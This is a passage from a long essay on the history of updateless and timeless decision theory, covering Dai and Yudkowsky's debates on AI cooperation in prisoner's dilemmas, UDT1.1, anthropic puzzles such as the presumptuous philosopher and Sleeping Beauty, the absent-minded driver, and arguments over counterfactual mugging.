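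Yudkowsky thought Dai had contradicted himself. Dai had used one argument to conclude that both people would defect, and then claimed that their decisions were unrelated. The decisions are physically independent, but both result from working out the answer to the same question, much as people in two distant galaxies would get the same result if they factorised 123,456. If we saw three such games between AIs from different civilisations end in cooperation, we would expect the fourth to end the same way.

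Dai replied with the example of a designer whose brain lesion makes him build an AI that defects, but doesn't otherwise affect his skill. If everyone else's AI cooperates, his AI wins every game. Yudkowsky granted that this could happen, but only if such lesions are rare and nobody can predict them. Otherwise the other AIs will expect defectors and defect too.

How rare defectors have to be for a TDT agent to cooperate depends on the payoffs. Suppose two players get 5 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and his victim gets 0. Suppose also that a TDT agent thinks a fraction *q* of its possible opponents reason as it does and the rest always defect. Its expected payoff is 5*q* from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it should cooperate if *q* is above 1/5. If the victim loses 35 instead of getting 0, *q* has to be above 9/10. Dai set out this reasoning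 in general terms as part of an eleven-step argument. Yudkowsky accepted most of the steps, including the conclusion that defectors would do somewhat better than TDT agents who cannot recognise them.

Dai and Yudkowsky still disagreed about the value of *q*. Dai argued that evolution could not have produced TDT, so most designers in the universe probably do not use it, and an AI that knows nothing about an alien AI's origins should defect. Yudkowsky thought that many different starting points lead to TDT once an agent can rewrite itself. Dai answered that an agent that always defects would gain nothing from switching unless it could prove to others that it had switched.

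Nesov doubted that cooperation would follow even between two agents who know they both use TDT. If players can randomise, many outcomes cannot be improved for both at once, including some in which one player always cooperates and the other only sometimes does. Choosing among these outcomes is a bargaining problem, and nobody had shown that it must end in full cooperation.

In a comment on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Dai then described a case in which a TDT agent would prefer to build an agent that doesn't run TDT. Omega has two AIs that run TDT and cannot modify themselves. You submit a third, and Omega shows its code to the other two. The AIs then play the game with the payoffs above, without knowing which opponent they face. If you submit a defector, each of Omega's AIs has an even chance of meeting it or the other TDT agent. Cooperating is then worth 2.5 to each of them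 and defecting is worth 1, so they cooperate and your AI gets 6. If you submit a TDT agent, everyone cooperates and your AI gets 5. Yudkowsky replied that the original TDT covered only problems in which the agent's payoff depends on what it decides, not on how it decides. He also wondered whether Omega's AIs might defect whenever you submit a defector, to deter you from submitting one, but he regarded the question of who moves first in such a contest as unsolved.

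Dai's formula cannot settle the dispute, because the dispute is about P_Y. Someone who thinks strangers' reasoning is closely linked will assign a high probability to the other player cooperating if S does, while someone who thinks it is not will assign the same probability whatever S does. Dai asked whether anyone could make sense of such problems without a formal theory of logical correlation. In 2002 he had assumed that two amnesiac prisoners who are not copies should defect, and in 2009 he still had no general way to tell when that assumption is correct.

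A mathematical intuition that is too good can also lead to worse outcomes. Dai considered two similar agents who move in turn, where the second has enough computing power to simulate the first. After running the simulation, the second agent knows the first's move for certain, so its own choice no longer seems to affect that move, and it defects. The first agent foresees this and defects too. Although S does not update on its input, in such a case it in effect updates on the results of its own calculations.

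### Two copies that must choose differently

The next fault arises even for exact copies with the same goal. Dai described it and proposed a fix in February 2010. His August 2009 version is now called UDT1, and the fixed version is called UDT1.1. *Timeline of decision theory* dates UDT1.1 to 18 February.

Omega tells you that it has copied you and given each copy a different number, 1 or 2. Yours is 1. Each copy chooses option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if the choices differ and nothing if they are the same.

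UDT1 receives the input "1" and has to work out what returning A would imply about the other copy, which receives the input "2". There are two possibilities:

- **The other copy also returns A.** By symmetry, if this copy returned B, the other would return B as well. Both outputs then lead to $0, and the copies fail.
- **The other copy returns B.** By symmetry, if this copy returned B, the other would return A. Both outputs then seem to lead to $10, so UDT1 is indifferent and might as well return A. But the other copy reasons in the same way and also returns A, so they fail again.

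UDT1.1 sets the input aside at first. It considers every policy, meaning every complete mapping from inputs to outputs, and works out what would happen in the world programs if S implemented it:

| Output for "1" | Output for "2" | Each copy receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two policies are equally good. Because both copies run the same program, they break the tie the same way. If they choose "A for 1, B for 2", each looks up its own input, so copy 1 returns A, copy 2 returns B, and both get $10.

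One reader argued that UDT1 can succeed here without the repair. Suppose an agent's mathematical intuition implies that the copy with the number 1 will return A and the copy with the number 2 will return B, whatever the other copy does. Each copy then concludes that only its expected output earns $10, and both expectations come true. Another reader called this cheating because whoever builds such an intuition has already chosen the policy and built it in. The first reader had shown that some UDT1 agents make the right choice, but not how an agent could reach it by reasoning about the problem.

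The repair follows the advice Nesov gave Dai in June 2009, to compare whole strategies and treat each action as part of a strategy. Dai had often described UDT1 as if it already did this, and had assumed that choosing the best output for each input would produce the best policy. The change makes a brute-force search much longer. With two possible outputs per input, two inputs allow four policies and twenty inputs allow more than a million.

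UDT1.1 works because the copies share a program and a goal, so each can pick a policy for both. Agents with different programs and goals cannot do this. Dai concluded that if reasoning about logical links is not always enough for two copies of one agent, it may never be enough for such agents to reach a good and fair outcome. He suggested first specifying a fair way to merge their preferences and then finding out how to get the agents to accept it.

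## What became of anthropic reasoning

Dai had started the list in 1998 partly to find out what an observer should expect. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA) both offer answers. In April 1999 Bostrom remarked that the main reason to adopt SIA seemed to be that it exactly cancels the doomsday argument. An early birth rank counts against a future with more people, and SIA favours that future by the same factor. Two days later Bostrom objected that SIA also makes you certain that infinitely many people exist if you gave this any chance at all. His best-known case against SIA is the presumptuous philosopher.

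### The presumptuous philosopher on the list

In Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher thought experiment, set in 2100, physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates that seem about equally plausible. On T1 the cosmos contains a trillion trillion observers, and on T2 it contains a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment that will refute one of the theories when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because T2 is about a trillion times more likely to be true. The self-indication assumption (SIA) implies that she is right, but Bostrom suspected that the Nobel committee would be reluctant to give her a prize. Neal (2006), a statistician, wrote that the Sleeping Beauty problem arguably supports SIA, while the presumptuous philosopher makes it look absurd.

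Dai's "SIA and the presumptuous philosopher", which the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates to 13 August 2002, two days after his framework for multiverse decision theory, turned the story into a choice about whether to run the experiment. One person faces this choice if T1 is true, but a trillion people face it if T2 is true, because the universe then consists of a trillion identical copies of that person's region. Running the experiment costs each person $1. Skipping it and assuming T2 costs nothing if T2 is true, but wastes $*x* on attempts to contact nonexistent copies if T1 is true.

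You can think of yourself as everyone who might be making this choice. Let *k* be how bad it is for a trillion copies to lose $1 each, compared with one person losing $1, and count a loss of $*x* as *x* times as bad as a loss of $1. If the theories are equally probable, the expected loss is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × *k* if you run the experiment and 1/2 × *x* if you skip it, so you should run it if *x* is more than 1 + *k*. You can instead think of yourself as just one person who assigns probability *q* to T1. The expected loss is then 1 if you run the experiment and *qx* if you skip it. Both approaches lead to the same choices if *q* = 1/(1 + *k*).

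| How bad the trillion losses are together (*k*) | Run the experiment if *x* exceeds | Matching probability of T1 (*q*) |
|---|---|---|
| As bad as one loss | $2 | 1/2 |
| 1,000 times as bad | $1,001 | 1/1,001 |
| A trillion times as bad | about $1 trillion | about one in a trillion |

The first row gives the probability SSA assigns to T1, and the last row gives SIA's. Dai thought *k* could lie anywhere between them, depending on one's "personal philosophy about the value of identical copies". He inferred that *q*, which he had called a probability, is also a value judgement, and that no principle of rational reasoning can determine it.

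He then admitted that he had "cheated a bit" by assuming that your own loss of $1 is equally bad under both theories. Without this assumption, you can fix *q* and adjust how much your own loss matters under T2. If *q* is 1/2, your dollar has to matter as much as all trillion copies' dollars combined, which Dai rejected as completely unintuitive. Under SIA it matters a trillionth as much as all of them combined, which is reasonable. But if T2 contains infinitely many copies, SIA makes both *q* and the badness of your own loss zero. Dai therefore went back to treating *q* as a value judgement. He found this somewhat unsatisfactory, but thought it might be the best solution.

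Dai also suggested that we side against the philosopher because we do not think a trillion losses are anywhere near a trillion times as bad as one. This explanation seems doubtful. Dai had replaced Bostrom's observers, who are different people, with copies. Someone can believe that a trillion different people losing a dollar each is a trillion times as bad as one person losing a dollar, and still find the philosopher ridiculous.

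### The philosopher and the power plant

Three weeks after he published UDT, Dai returned to the story in *Torture vs. Dust vs. the Presumptuous Philosopher* (Dai, 2009). The experiment still costs a dollar. If the physicists skip it and T1 is true, they will build a power plant based on T2, and it will explode and kill someone.

An agent running UDT doesn't update even on the fact that it exists, so it splits its weight equally between world programs in which T1 holds and those in which T2 holds. The T2 programs call its decision algorithm about a trillion times as often, so skipping the experiment saves a trillion people a dollar each under T2 for every person it kills under T1.

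Suppose the agent values a life at $10 million. If it adds up gains and losses, skipping the experiment saves 1/2 × $1 trillion, or $500 billion, and costs 1/2 × $10 million, or $5 million, so it should skip the experiment. If it instead cares about the average per decision-maker, skipping saves 50 cents and costs $5 million, so it should run the experiment. Dai compared this choice to Yudkowsky's "torture vs. dust specks" puzzle, which asks whether it is worse for one person to be tortured or for an enormous number of people to each get a speck of dust in the eye.

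A bet shows how these rules correspond to probabilities. Suppose everyone can buy a ticket for *c* dollars that pays $1 if T2 is true. For every buyer who loses *c* dollars under T1, a trillion buyers gain 1 − *c* dollars under T2.

- An agent that adds up the results should buy at any price below 10^12/(10^12 + 1), which is SIA's probability for T2.
- An agent that averages them should buy at any price below 1/2, which is SSA's.

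Dai mentioned that he had argued for another rule, which discounts individuals by a measure based on complexity. If it takes about 40 extra bits to specify one person among a trillion, each counts for 2^(−40) as much as someone who is alone, and all of them together count for roughly one person. The fair price is then close to 1/2 again. Similarly, *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher* contrasts SIA with prediction by the universal distribution, which makes the larger universe only a few times as likely.

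Dai concluded that UDT "converts anthropic reasoning problems into ethical problems". Someone with firm views about probability and weak moral views could adjust their moral views to fit, and someone with firm moral views could instead adjust weak views about probability. One could also argue that the two subjects should not be so closely connected and that the whole approach is therefore mistaken. Dai had wavered between the first two options.

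The connection can expose conflicts between a person's beliefs and values. One commenter pointed out that a utility maximiser who accepts SIA must accept a 50 per cent chance of killing someone to save $1. Another worried that a strong but harmful intuition about one subject could now distort judgments about the other. A third suggested using the same kind of stakes on both sides, with a choice between one dust speck per person if the world is large and a hundred per person if it is small. This removes the comparison between money and lives, but the agent still needs a rule for combining people's interests. An agent that adds them up prefers the hundred specks in the small world, while one that averages them prefers the single speck in the large world.

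A commenter called SforSingularity cared only about the world he was in, so he would pay for the experiment. He took this to mean that he implicitly rejected SIA. But if T2 is true, his actual world contains a trillion people who pay. To justify paying, he also has to say that their losses do not simply add up.

Others defended the philosopher. One argued that she would have a good record, because the known universe has repeatedly turned out to be bigger than people had thought. Someone objected that the steady-state theory implied a larger universe than the Big Bang but had still lost to it. The defender answered that the philosopher did not have to pick the right theory every time, as long as the universe turned out to be big in the end.

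The difficulty with infinity is more serious. One commenter imagined an endless list of theories in which the *n*th has probability 2^(−*n*) and predicts a trillion to the power of *n* observers. SIA multiplies each probability by the number of observers, so every theory gets half a trillion times the weight of the one before it, and the weights cannot add up to one. An agent that adds up value across people has the same problem even without SIA, because its expected totals are infinite. Bostrom's 1999 objection to SIA therefore applies to this way of valuing people as well.

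Someone on LessWrong proposed avoiding this by ruling out only those hypotheses on which you would not exist. Dai replied that he had considered and rejected the idea before he settled on UDT. He pointed out that T1 and T2 are not complete hypotheses, because neither predicts anything without initial conditions. Suppose a universe of T1's size has a one in 10^40 chance of containing someone with exactly your memories. A universe with a trillion times as many observers then has a chance of about one in 10^28. Ruling out the universes without such a person therefore favours T2 by a factor of a trillion, as the philosopher said.

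### One red room and a googolplex of green ones

In the August 2009 discussion of *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky had noticed a surprising consequence of the theory. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, you wake in a red room. If it lands heads, one copy of you wakes in a red room and a googolplex of copies (1 followed by 10^100 zeros) wake in green ones. If you wake and see red, what should you think about how the coin landed?

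Under SSA you should be almost certain that the coin landed tails, since after heads you would almost certainly have seen green. Yudkowsky had reasoned this way about Dai's copying question in 1997, using an example with two coins. If coin A lands heads, he tosses coin B, and if B also lands heads, he gives you $20. If you don't get $20, the probability that A landed tails is two-thirds. The red room is the same kind of evidence for tails, but much stronger.

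An agent running UDT that sees red behaves as if tails had a probability of 50 per cent, because exactly one instance receives the input "red" whichever way the coin lands. The copies in green rooms receive a different input, so the agent's choice on seeing red affects them only if its bets do. Yudkowsky called this "a huge bullet to bite even by my standards". He thought it meant either accepting SIA or giving up anthropic reasoning entirely. SIA also gives 50 per cent, because the extra observers make heads more probable by the same factor that they make seeing red less probable.

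He did not reject the theory. An agent that expects counterfactual muggings would want to behave this way, and he thought people might have to accept Dai's algorithm unless someone found a simpler one. But he could not yet say what its behaviour implied about belief. Another participant had already accepted the more radical reading. On that view, there is no probability that the coin landed heads or that you are a brain formed by chance, only the fraction of what matters that brains with your decision algorithm can affect. Someone else was not very surprised by the red room but wanted a longer, clearer explanation.

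Yudkowsky's 50 per cent depends on a rule for combining value that he did not state. Suppose there are 99 green rooms instead of a googolplex, and anyone who sees red can buy a ticket that pays $1 on tails. At a price of *c*, the buyer gains 1 − *c* after tails and loses *c* after heads. An agent that adds up gains and losses across its copies should pay up to 50 cents. An agent that maximises the average over its copies divides the loss after heads by 100, so it should pay up to 100/101 of a dollar, or about 99 cents, which is also SSA's probability of tails. With a googolplex of green rooms, this agent should pay almost the full dollar. UDT therefore leads to SIA's bet only for agents that add up value across copies.

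### Sleeping Beauty's ticket

This dependence on values is central to the theory of the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017), he tries to find the right decision in such problems without calculating anthropic probabilities, and he describes his theory as the anthropic version of UDT. His main example is Sleeping Beauty, who wakes on Monday and, if a coin lands tails, again on Tuesday. When she wakes, the probability of tails is 2/3 under SIA and 1/2 under SSA.

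Armstrong first assumes that an agent can commit herself to a future decision, unless she will forget the commitment or want something different by then. On Sunday, before the experiment begins, there is only one Beauty and she knows which day it is. Suppose that at each waking she can pay *x* dollars for a ticket that pays $1 on tails, and that all the money goes to a cause she cares about. Buying leads to two gains after tails and one loss after heads, so it is worth

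1/2 × 2(1 − *x*) − 1/2 × *x*

which is positive if *x* is below 2/3. On Sunday she should commit to buying below this price, and she should keep to that when she wakes.

A second principle covers a variant in which a machine creates one person after heads and two after tails, so there is no Sunday. The principle is that if two problems have the same agents, choices, consequences and probabilities, the agents should decide the same way in both, however the problems came about. Armstrong supports this by asking whether a Beauty who had forgotten her whole earlier life would pay to remember it briefly while she decides. He thinks she would not, because it is hard to see what she could learn that would help.

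Her highest price depends on how she combines the results, and it changes if she learns that today is Monday:

| What Beauty maximises | Highest price on waking | Highest price on learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
| The total, for a cause or for everyone's welfare | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| The average over her wakings | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The first row matches SIA's probabilities of tails in both situations, and the second matches SSA's. In each row the price changes exactly as the corresponding probability does under ordinary updating, so neither kind of Beauty is inconsistent.

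The average can also include people outside the experiment. If there are *N* of them and the machine creates the participants, the loss after heads is spread over *N* + 1 people and the two gains after tails over *N* + 2. The highest price is then (2*N* + 2)/(3*N* + 4), which equals the probability that SSA gave in the copying question of 1997 after Bostrom added outsiders to the reference class. Armstrong identifies the reference class with the people Beauty cares about, so the question of who belongs in it, which Dai had called a serious problem in 2001, becomes a question of whose welfare to average.

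Selfish agents are harder to deal with. Two selfish copies may both want "everything to me", but they disagree about which outcomes are better because "me" refers to different people. Armstrong distinguishes psychological selfishness from physical selfishness and finds that they lead to different decisions, as in the case of the machine that creates people. If Beauty identifies with whoever has her mind, she exists whichever way the coin lands and counts one ticket as her own. Buying is then worth 1/2 × (1 − *x*) − 1/2 × *x*, so she should pay up to 1/2.

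Now suppose she identifies with her body. The machine fills room 1 whichever way the coin lands and room 2 only after tails, and she does not know which room she is in. A policy of buying is worth 1/2 × (1 − *x*) − 1/2 × *x* to the body in room 1, and 1/2 × (1 − *x*) to the body in room 2, which cannot lose because it exists only after tails. If both bodies count equally, she should pay up to 2/3. She has the same evidence about the coin as the selfish person in the previous case, but a different idea of who she is.

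An observer also can't work out Beauty's probability from the price she pays. She will pay up to 2/3 if she uses SIA and considers only the ticket in front of her, or if she uses SSA and takes into account that she buys at every waking. If she combines SIA with this second way of counting, she will pay up to 4/5, because she counts the extra waking twice. At 75 cents a ticket, she would then lose an average of 12.5 cents per experiment.

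Armstrong uses "self-confirming linkings" to extend the theory to agents who are not identical. If two agents both believe that each will buy a ticket only if the other does, and both act on this belief, the belief is true. He proposes that agents openly promise to act on such links. This would help strangers who can make credible promises, but Dai and Yudkowsky had disagreed about AIs that could not prove anything about themselves to each other.

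### "Under the rug"

Later, on LessWrong, a commenter told Dai it was ironic that he had invented UDT to figure out anthropic reasoning, since the theory "mostly pushes the problem under the rug". Dai replied that he was not trying to hide this, and quoted his own sentence about converting anthropic problems into ethical ones.

The critic could not accept that such problems have no definite answer. Someone who goes through many rounds of copying will observe some long-run frequency, though nobody knows what it will be. It might depend on the thickness of the silicon wafers in the computers that run the copies, or only on the program, but the critic thought it could not depend on anyone's values.

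Dai answered with a game. In each round, an experimenter makes two copies of a person called A and calls them B and C. Each of the three guesses whether he is A and then learns the answer. The experimenter then copies each of them again and gives the new copy a cake if the guess was right. At the end of the round, the experimenter deletes everyone except A, who starts the next round. A always remembers having been A, so his observed frequency of being A is 100 per cent. But if all three guess "not A", they earn two cakes per round, while guessing "A" earns them only one. Dai concluded that observed frequencies may not matter much to the decision. He had used the same device against Finney in 1997.

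The critic said that killing observers to change the frequency was cheating. If you count everyone who learns their label, one in three is A, and someone who assigns that probability to being A would guess "not A" and earn the extra cake. Dai's game therefore shows that survivors' memories can mislead, but it doesn't refute someone who counts the deleted people too.

Another participant argued that there is no single frequency to discover, because different copies will observe different ones, and a few will even find secret messages in Morse code. The critic pointed out that a coin toss also splits observers, in a sense, yet we see heads about half the time rather than the chaos this view seems to predict. The other participant replied that we are much more probable than the copies who see chaos, and therefore matter more to decisions. The critic thought this sounded like a restatement of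 the assumption that some observers are more real than others.

### What will I see?

Suppose an experimenter is about to make copies of someone, so that one wakes in a red room and 99 wake in green ones. The person has no bets to place and only wants to know which colour he will see. Can he use UDT to find out?

One could argue that Beauty's betting prices are her probabilities, because a probability is the price at which someone would trade a bet. She has a price for every bet she could make, and her prices change correctly when she learns what day it is. It is hard to say what further information a probability would give her. But if she switches from caring about her total winnings across awakenings to caring about the average, her price for tails falls from 2/3 to 1/2, even though she has learned nothing about the coin and most people would not say that her belief about it had changed.

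More plausibly, the question has no answer. As early as 2001, Dai held that one can choose without asking it. Armstrong explains why it might seem meaningful anyway. Our sense of personal identity evolved to help us plan in a world without duplication or amnesia, so we should not trust our intuitions about cases that involve them. The usual arguments for having probabilities also don't determine which probability to use here. Beauty's long-run frequency of tails is 2/3 if she counts wakings and 1/2 if she counts experiments. In the coloured-rooms case, everyone can agree that one copy will see red and 99 will see green, which seems to leave nothing to disagree about. Matolcsi's 2026 advice to ask only which action is better fits this view.

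The critic's coin toss is the best reason to think that UDT leaves part of anthropic reasoning unexplained. If all outcomes occur, a complete list of who sees what includes people who see a thousand heads in a row, but it does not explain why we should not expect to be among them. UDASSA is at least an attempt to explain this, since it gives every experience a probability. Under UDT the weights guide choices, and if they only express how much one cares, they cannot explain what anyone has seen.

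The question also returns for anyone selfish. One commenter on *Torture vs. Dust vs. the Presumptuous Philosopher* complained that UDT corrects mistakes in the usual theories but "pushes the buck to unspecified 'preference'". Someone replied in defence that a person's views about SIA can reveal something about his preferences. The approach works for an altruist, who can say how much he values each copy's welfare without knowing which one he will be. But suppose the man about to wake in the coloured rooms hates red light, cares only about himself, and can pay to have the red room repainted. He needs to know how much the copy in that room counts as his own future, and UDT requires him to supply the answer as part of his utility function.

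## Which all-universes assumptions the theory keeps and which it drops

An agent that runs UDT needs a list of worlds, a utility function over their histories, and a way to estimate what its outputs would lead to. The theories debated on the everything list needed more, and between them relied on five assumptions about the ensemble and the observer's place in it. Removing these assumptions one at a time shows whether UDT's formula still gives an answer and whether that answer changes.

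| Assumption | What UDT has in its place | Does UDT need the assumption? |
|---|---|---|
| All universes exist | The worlds the agent cares about, real or not | No, though it gives some people their best reason to accept UDT's verdicts |
| There is an objective measure | Weights that belong to the utility function | No, but the agent needs some weights |
| One is a random draw from a reference class | Every place where the output for the current input makes a difference | No |
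| Every universe is computable | Any mathematical structure the agent can reason about | No |
| One's instances have a location in each world | Logical dependence on the agent's output | Only in this altered form |

### All of mathematics as a default setting

The last example in *Towards a New Decision Theory* applies the algorithm to Tegmark's Level IV multiverse, in which every mathematical structure exists physically. Most structures are not programs, so a list of programs no longer covers everything the AI might care about. Dai suggests a utility function over long conjunctions of sentences in formal set theory. The AI would then "optimize" all of mathematics, or at least the parts that depend logically on its decisions and that it can reason or form intuitions about.

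The AI can try to make some mathematical statements true. For example, "the tails run of this world program ends with a balance of $10,100" is a mathematical statement, and in counterfactual mugging with a perfect predictor it is true only if S returns "give $100". This sounds absurd because most of mathematics, such as the fact that there are infinitely many prime numbers, doesn't depend on what anyone does.

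Dai recommended Level IV as the "default setting" for a general decision theory because we cannot rule out that all mathematical structures exist physically, and because we may have preferences about the structures themselves, whether or not they exist physically. Neither reason requires the ensemble to exist. An agent with narrower interests can use the same set-up with a utility function that ignores most structures. But an agent built with preferences about only one universe has no guidance if it later learns of others. The drawback is that someone would have to solve logical uncertainty and translate human preferences for every mathematical domain, not only for a few programs.

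The formula works even if the list contains only one world. It has no term for existence because the builders specify which worlds S should care about, but not which ones are real.

### The absent-minded driver

Refusing to update doesn't require an ensemble either. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described a suitable case in 1997, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. A man drives home at night along a road with two exits. The first leads to a dangerous district (worth 0 to him) and the second leads home (worth 4). If he misses both, he spends the night in a motel (worth 1). The exits look the same, and he will not remember whether he has already passed one.

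He has to follow the same rule at both exits because he cannot tell them apart. If the rule is to leave, he gets 0, and if it is to continue, he gets 1. He does better by leaving it to chance. If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, the trip is worth

*p*(1 − *p*) × 4 + *p*² × 1 = 4*p* − 3*p*²

which is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now suppose he adopts this plan, comes to an exit, and updates. He reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so he gives 3/5 to being at the first and 2/5 to being at the second. From the first exit onwards, a rule of continuing with probability *p* is worth 4*p* − 3*p*². From the second it is worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*. He therefore wants to maximise

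3/5 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*p*)

The driver calculates an expected payoff of 1.6 for continuing with probability *p* = 2/3 but 1.8 for *p* = 1/3, so he switches to the plan that looks better. But drivers who continue with probability 1/3 average only 1 per trip. His calculation is wrong because it double-counts trips that reach both exits, using the payoff of the whole rule each time.

He can correct this by considering a change only at the present exit and keeping to the plan at the other. Leaving is then worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1, also 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. This is the equilibrium test from Dai's 2002 framework, and it works here. But it requires a probability for each exit, which he could compute only because he already had a plan.

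An agent running UDT skips all of this. The world program calls S at each exit with the same input, and S returns a number *p*, which the program uses as the chance of continuing. S maximises 4*p* − 3*p*² and returns 2/3. Both exits are on one road in one world. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, which a newcomer to LessWrong posted in May 2010, made a similar point about the theory in general, saying that its simple "lesson" about how to attack such problems is easy to separate from the rest of Dai's post.

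The driver's case is easy, though. He was certain to reach an exit, so seeing one rules out no possible course of events, and he never has to give anything up for an outcome that did not happen.

### Paying with two worlds or with one

In Dai's version of counterfactual mugging, an agent is asked to give up $100 after heads for the sake of $10,000 after tails. Under UDT's formula, the agent should pay if heads and tails have equal weight, whether or not both outcomes are real. The justification for the equal weights depends on whether both are real.

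Suppose a quantum event decided the toss and the many-worlds interpretation is true, so both outcomes are real. If you pay, someone who shares your whole past up to the toss is $10,000 richer. He gains a hundred times what you give up, so you should pay if you value a dollar of his at more than one cent of your own. Most people would probably value a near-copy of themselves at least that much.

But even though he is real, you have no reason to pay if you care only about your own money and do not regard him as yourself. Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, called such values "indexical" because they depend on who and where one is. UDT's utility function excludes them because it ranks the histories of worlds without reference to "me". Dai pointed out that humans do seem to have indexical values, and listed what to do about them as an open problem.

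Now suppose there is only one world and the coin landed heads in it, so nobody gets $10,000. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, posted in November 2023, asks what could move someone who was not "born" an updateless agent to pay. Paying seems bad from their current perspective, so the reason has to come from somewhere else.

One possible reason is that you care directly about what would have happened. You could want the tails world to go well even though it isn't real, much as the speaker in Garrabrant's dialogue wished a stopped simulation well. If only one world exists, giving both worlds equal weight amounts to having this preference. The preference is consistent but unusual, and someone who lacks it won't acquire it from the formula.

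Another argument for paying is that Omega might make its prediction by simulating you, and you might be the simulation. Let *q* be the probability that you are, and suppose you care about the real person's money. If you are the simulation, paying earns the real person $10,000. If you are real, paying costs $100. You should pay if 10,000*q* is more than 100(1 − *q*), which means *q* is above 1/101. Even an orthodox causal decision theorist can accept this argument.

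The argument has several weaknesses. Omega must have told the simulation that the coin landed heads when it had landed tails, although in the story Omega never lies. A coarse simulation of a complicated agent may also give a different answer from the agent itself. Omega could also learn how an agent that wants paperclips decides by simulating one that reasons identically but wants staplers, and this simulated agent would not want to help the real one. Finally, the argument requires a value for *q*, so it relies on the anthropic reasoning that UDT was supposed to make unnecessary.

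### Choosing as one would have committed oneself to choose

The most popular defence of paying in a single world is that before the toss, when both outcomes are still possible, being disposed to pay is worth $4,950 on average. An agent that normally updates should therefore commit itself to paying, if it can. Because it does not know which problems of this kind it will meet, it should make one general commitment to act from now on as it would have wanted to commit itself to act. *Disentangling four motivations* calls such an agent "Son of X", where X is its previous decision theory.

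Philosophers reached related ideas without starting from a multiverse. According to a passage quoted in *Timeline of decision theory*, David Gauthier advocated "global policy selection" in 1994, which means first picking the best overall policy and then doing what it prescribes. According to the same passage, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne applied the idea to an infinite decision problem in 2004, and Christopher Meacham proposed a procedure similar to Dai's in 2010. Meacham's rule is roughly to do what you would have bound yourself to do. Gauthier's proposal came fifteen years before Dai's post, so the idea of choosing policies does not depend on the list's debates, though Dai may have reached it through them.

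A recent argument connects policy choice with the axiom of independence. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) quotes a December 2022 comment in which Garrabrant wrote that every argument for utility he knew of assumes that you stop caring about possible worlds once an observation has ruled them out. He concluded that expected utility maximisation is a mistake. The post compares this with an investor whose wealth multiplies from one bet to the next. If each bet doubles her wealth on heads and cuts it to 40 per cent on tails, average wealth across many investors grows by 20 per cent a round, but an investor who gets one head and one tail is left with 80 per cent of what she had. She has only one life in one world, and she has to evaluate her whole sequence of bets together.

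The comparison supports choosing whole policies, but Garrabrant's conclusion about utility does not follow from UDT. Dai's formula still maximises expected utility, but across all worlds instead of within one branch. *On The Independence Axiom* itself grants that independence is "very nearly trivially true" for an ideal reasoner who surveys all possible histories and picks one complete plan. Such a reasoner closely resembles UDT1.1.

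Commitment also justifies less than UDT recommends. Suppose Omega made its prediction before you committed. If you were a causal decision theorist when you committed, you have no reason to pay, because your commitment cannot have caused the prediction, but if you were an evidential one, you may still pay, because your commitment is evidence of what Omega predicted. UDT makes no such distinction. If Omega's demand is the first thing that ever happens to you, you had no earlier chance to commit, so the defence gives you no reason to pay. UDT still recommends paying if it gives enough weight to the world where the coin fell the other way.

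One could answer that the relevant commitment is the one you would have made from behind a thicker veil of ignorance. A commenter on Dai's 2023 post imagined an extreme version, in which an agent has just woken up with its utility function beside it in a sealed envelope. Before opening the envelope, it can commit to cooperate with everyone else who is ever in the same situation. UDT does not go back that far, since its agents start with a utility function. But once the commitment is hypothetical, it is hard to say why it should date from just before the toss, or from before the agent knew anything, rather than from even earlier.

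Agents also might not want to make the general commitment. Dai (2023) thought a major argument for UDT was that other agents would choose to become more like it. He saw the lone causal reasoner among cooperators as undermining this argument, because such an agent has no wish to join the others. Someone replied that the smaller of two groups always has this advantage if each group cares only about its own members. Dai answered that a single TDT agent among causal reasoners gains nothing, so group size alone cannot be the explanation.

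### The case against paying for a lost world

Critics of updateless theories can agree that being disposed to pay is valuable, but they deny that this makes paying rational. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains the standard view in *On Functional Decision Theory*, his review of a variant of UDT that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in 2017. On that view, it would be better to be irrational in some situations.

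In Schwarz's example, Stormy knows of an indiscretion by Donald and considers blackmailing him. If he refuses to pay and exposes her as a blackmailer, his indiscretion also becomes public, and both of them suffer. He would do better to pay, and because she knows this, she has a reason to blackmail him. If he were known to be the kind of man who would expose her even when it hurt him too, she would leave him alone. On the standard view, he would be lucky to have such a character, but exposing her would still be a mistake once she had blackmailed him.

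In the mugging, this means that a person who has bound himself to pay will pay, and was wise to bind himself. It doesn't follow that someone who is free to keep the $100 should hand it over. If a counterpart exists who gets the $10,000, his benefit is still a reason to pay after the toss. Without him, the payer has only his past interest in a bet he has lost. I think this is the strongest objection to UDT's verdict in a single world, and the formula doesn't resolve it, because the utility function it starts with already counts the world where the payer would have won.

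Replacing the coin with a mathematical fact makes the difficulty worse. Suppose Omega bets on whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd or even. If the digit is even, it is even in every universe, so someone who believes in all of Tegmark's structures will still find none in which it is odd. *Disentangling four motivations* considers preferences about such impossible worlds nonsensical. A believer in the ensemble has one reply, which is that Omega may have made the opposite bet on the same digit in some other universe, and your policy could then help somebody there. This argument works only if such a universe exists and your choice affects what happens in it.

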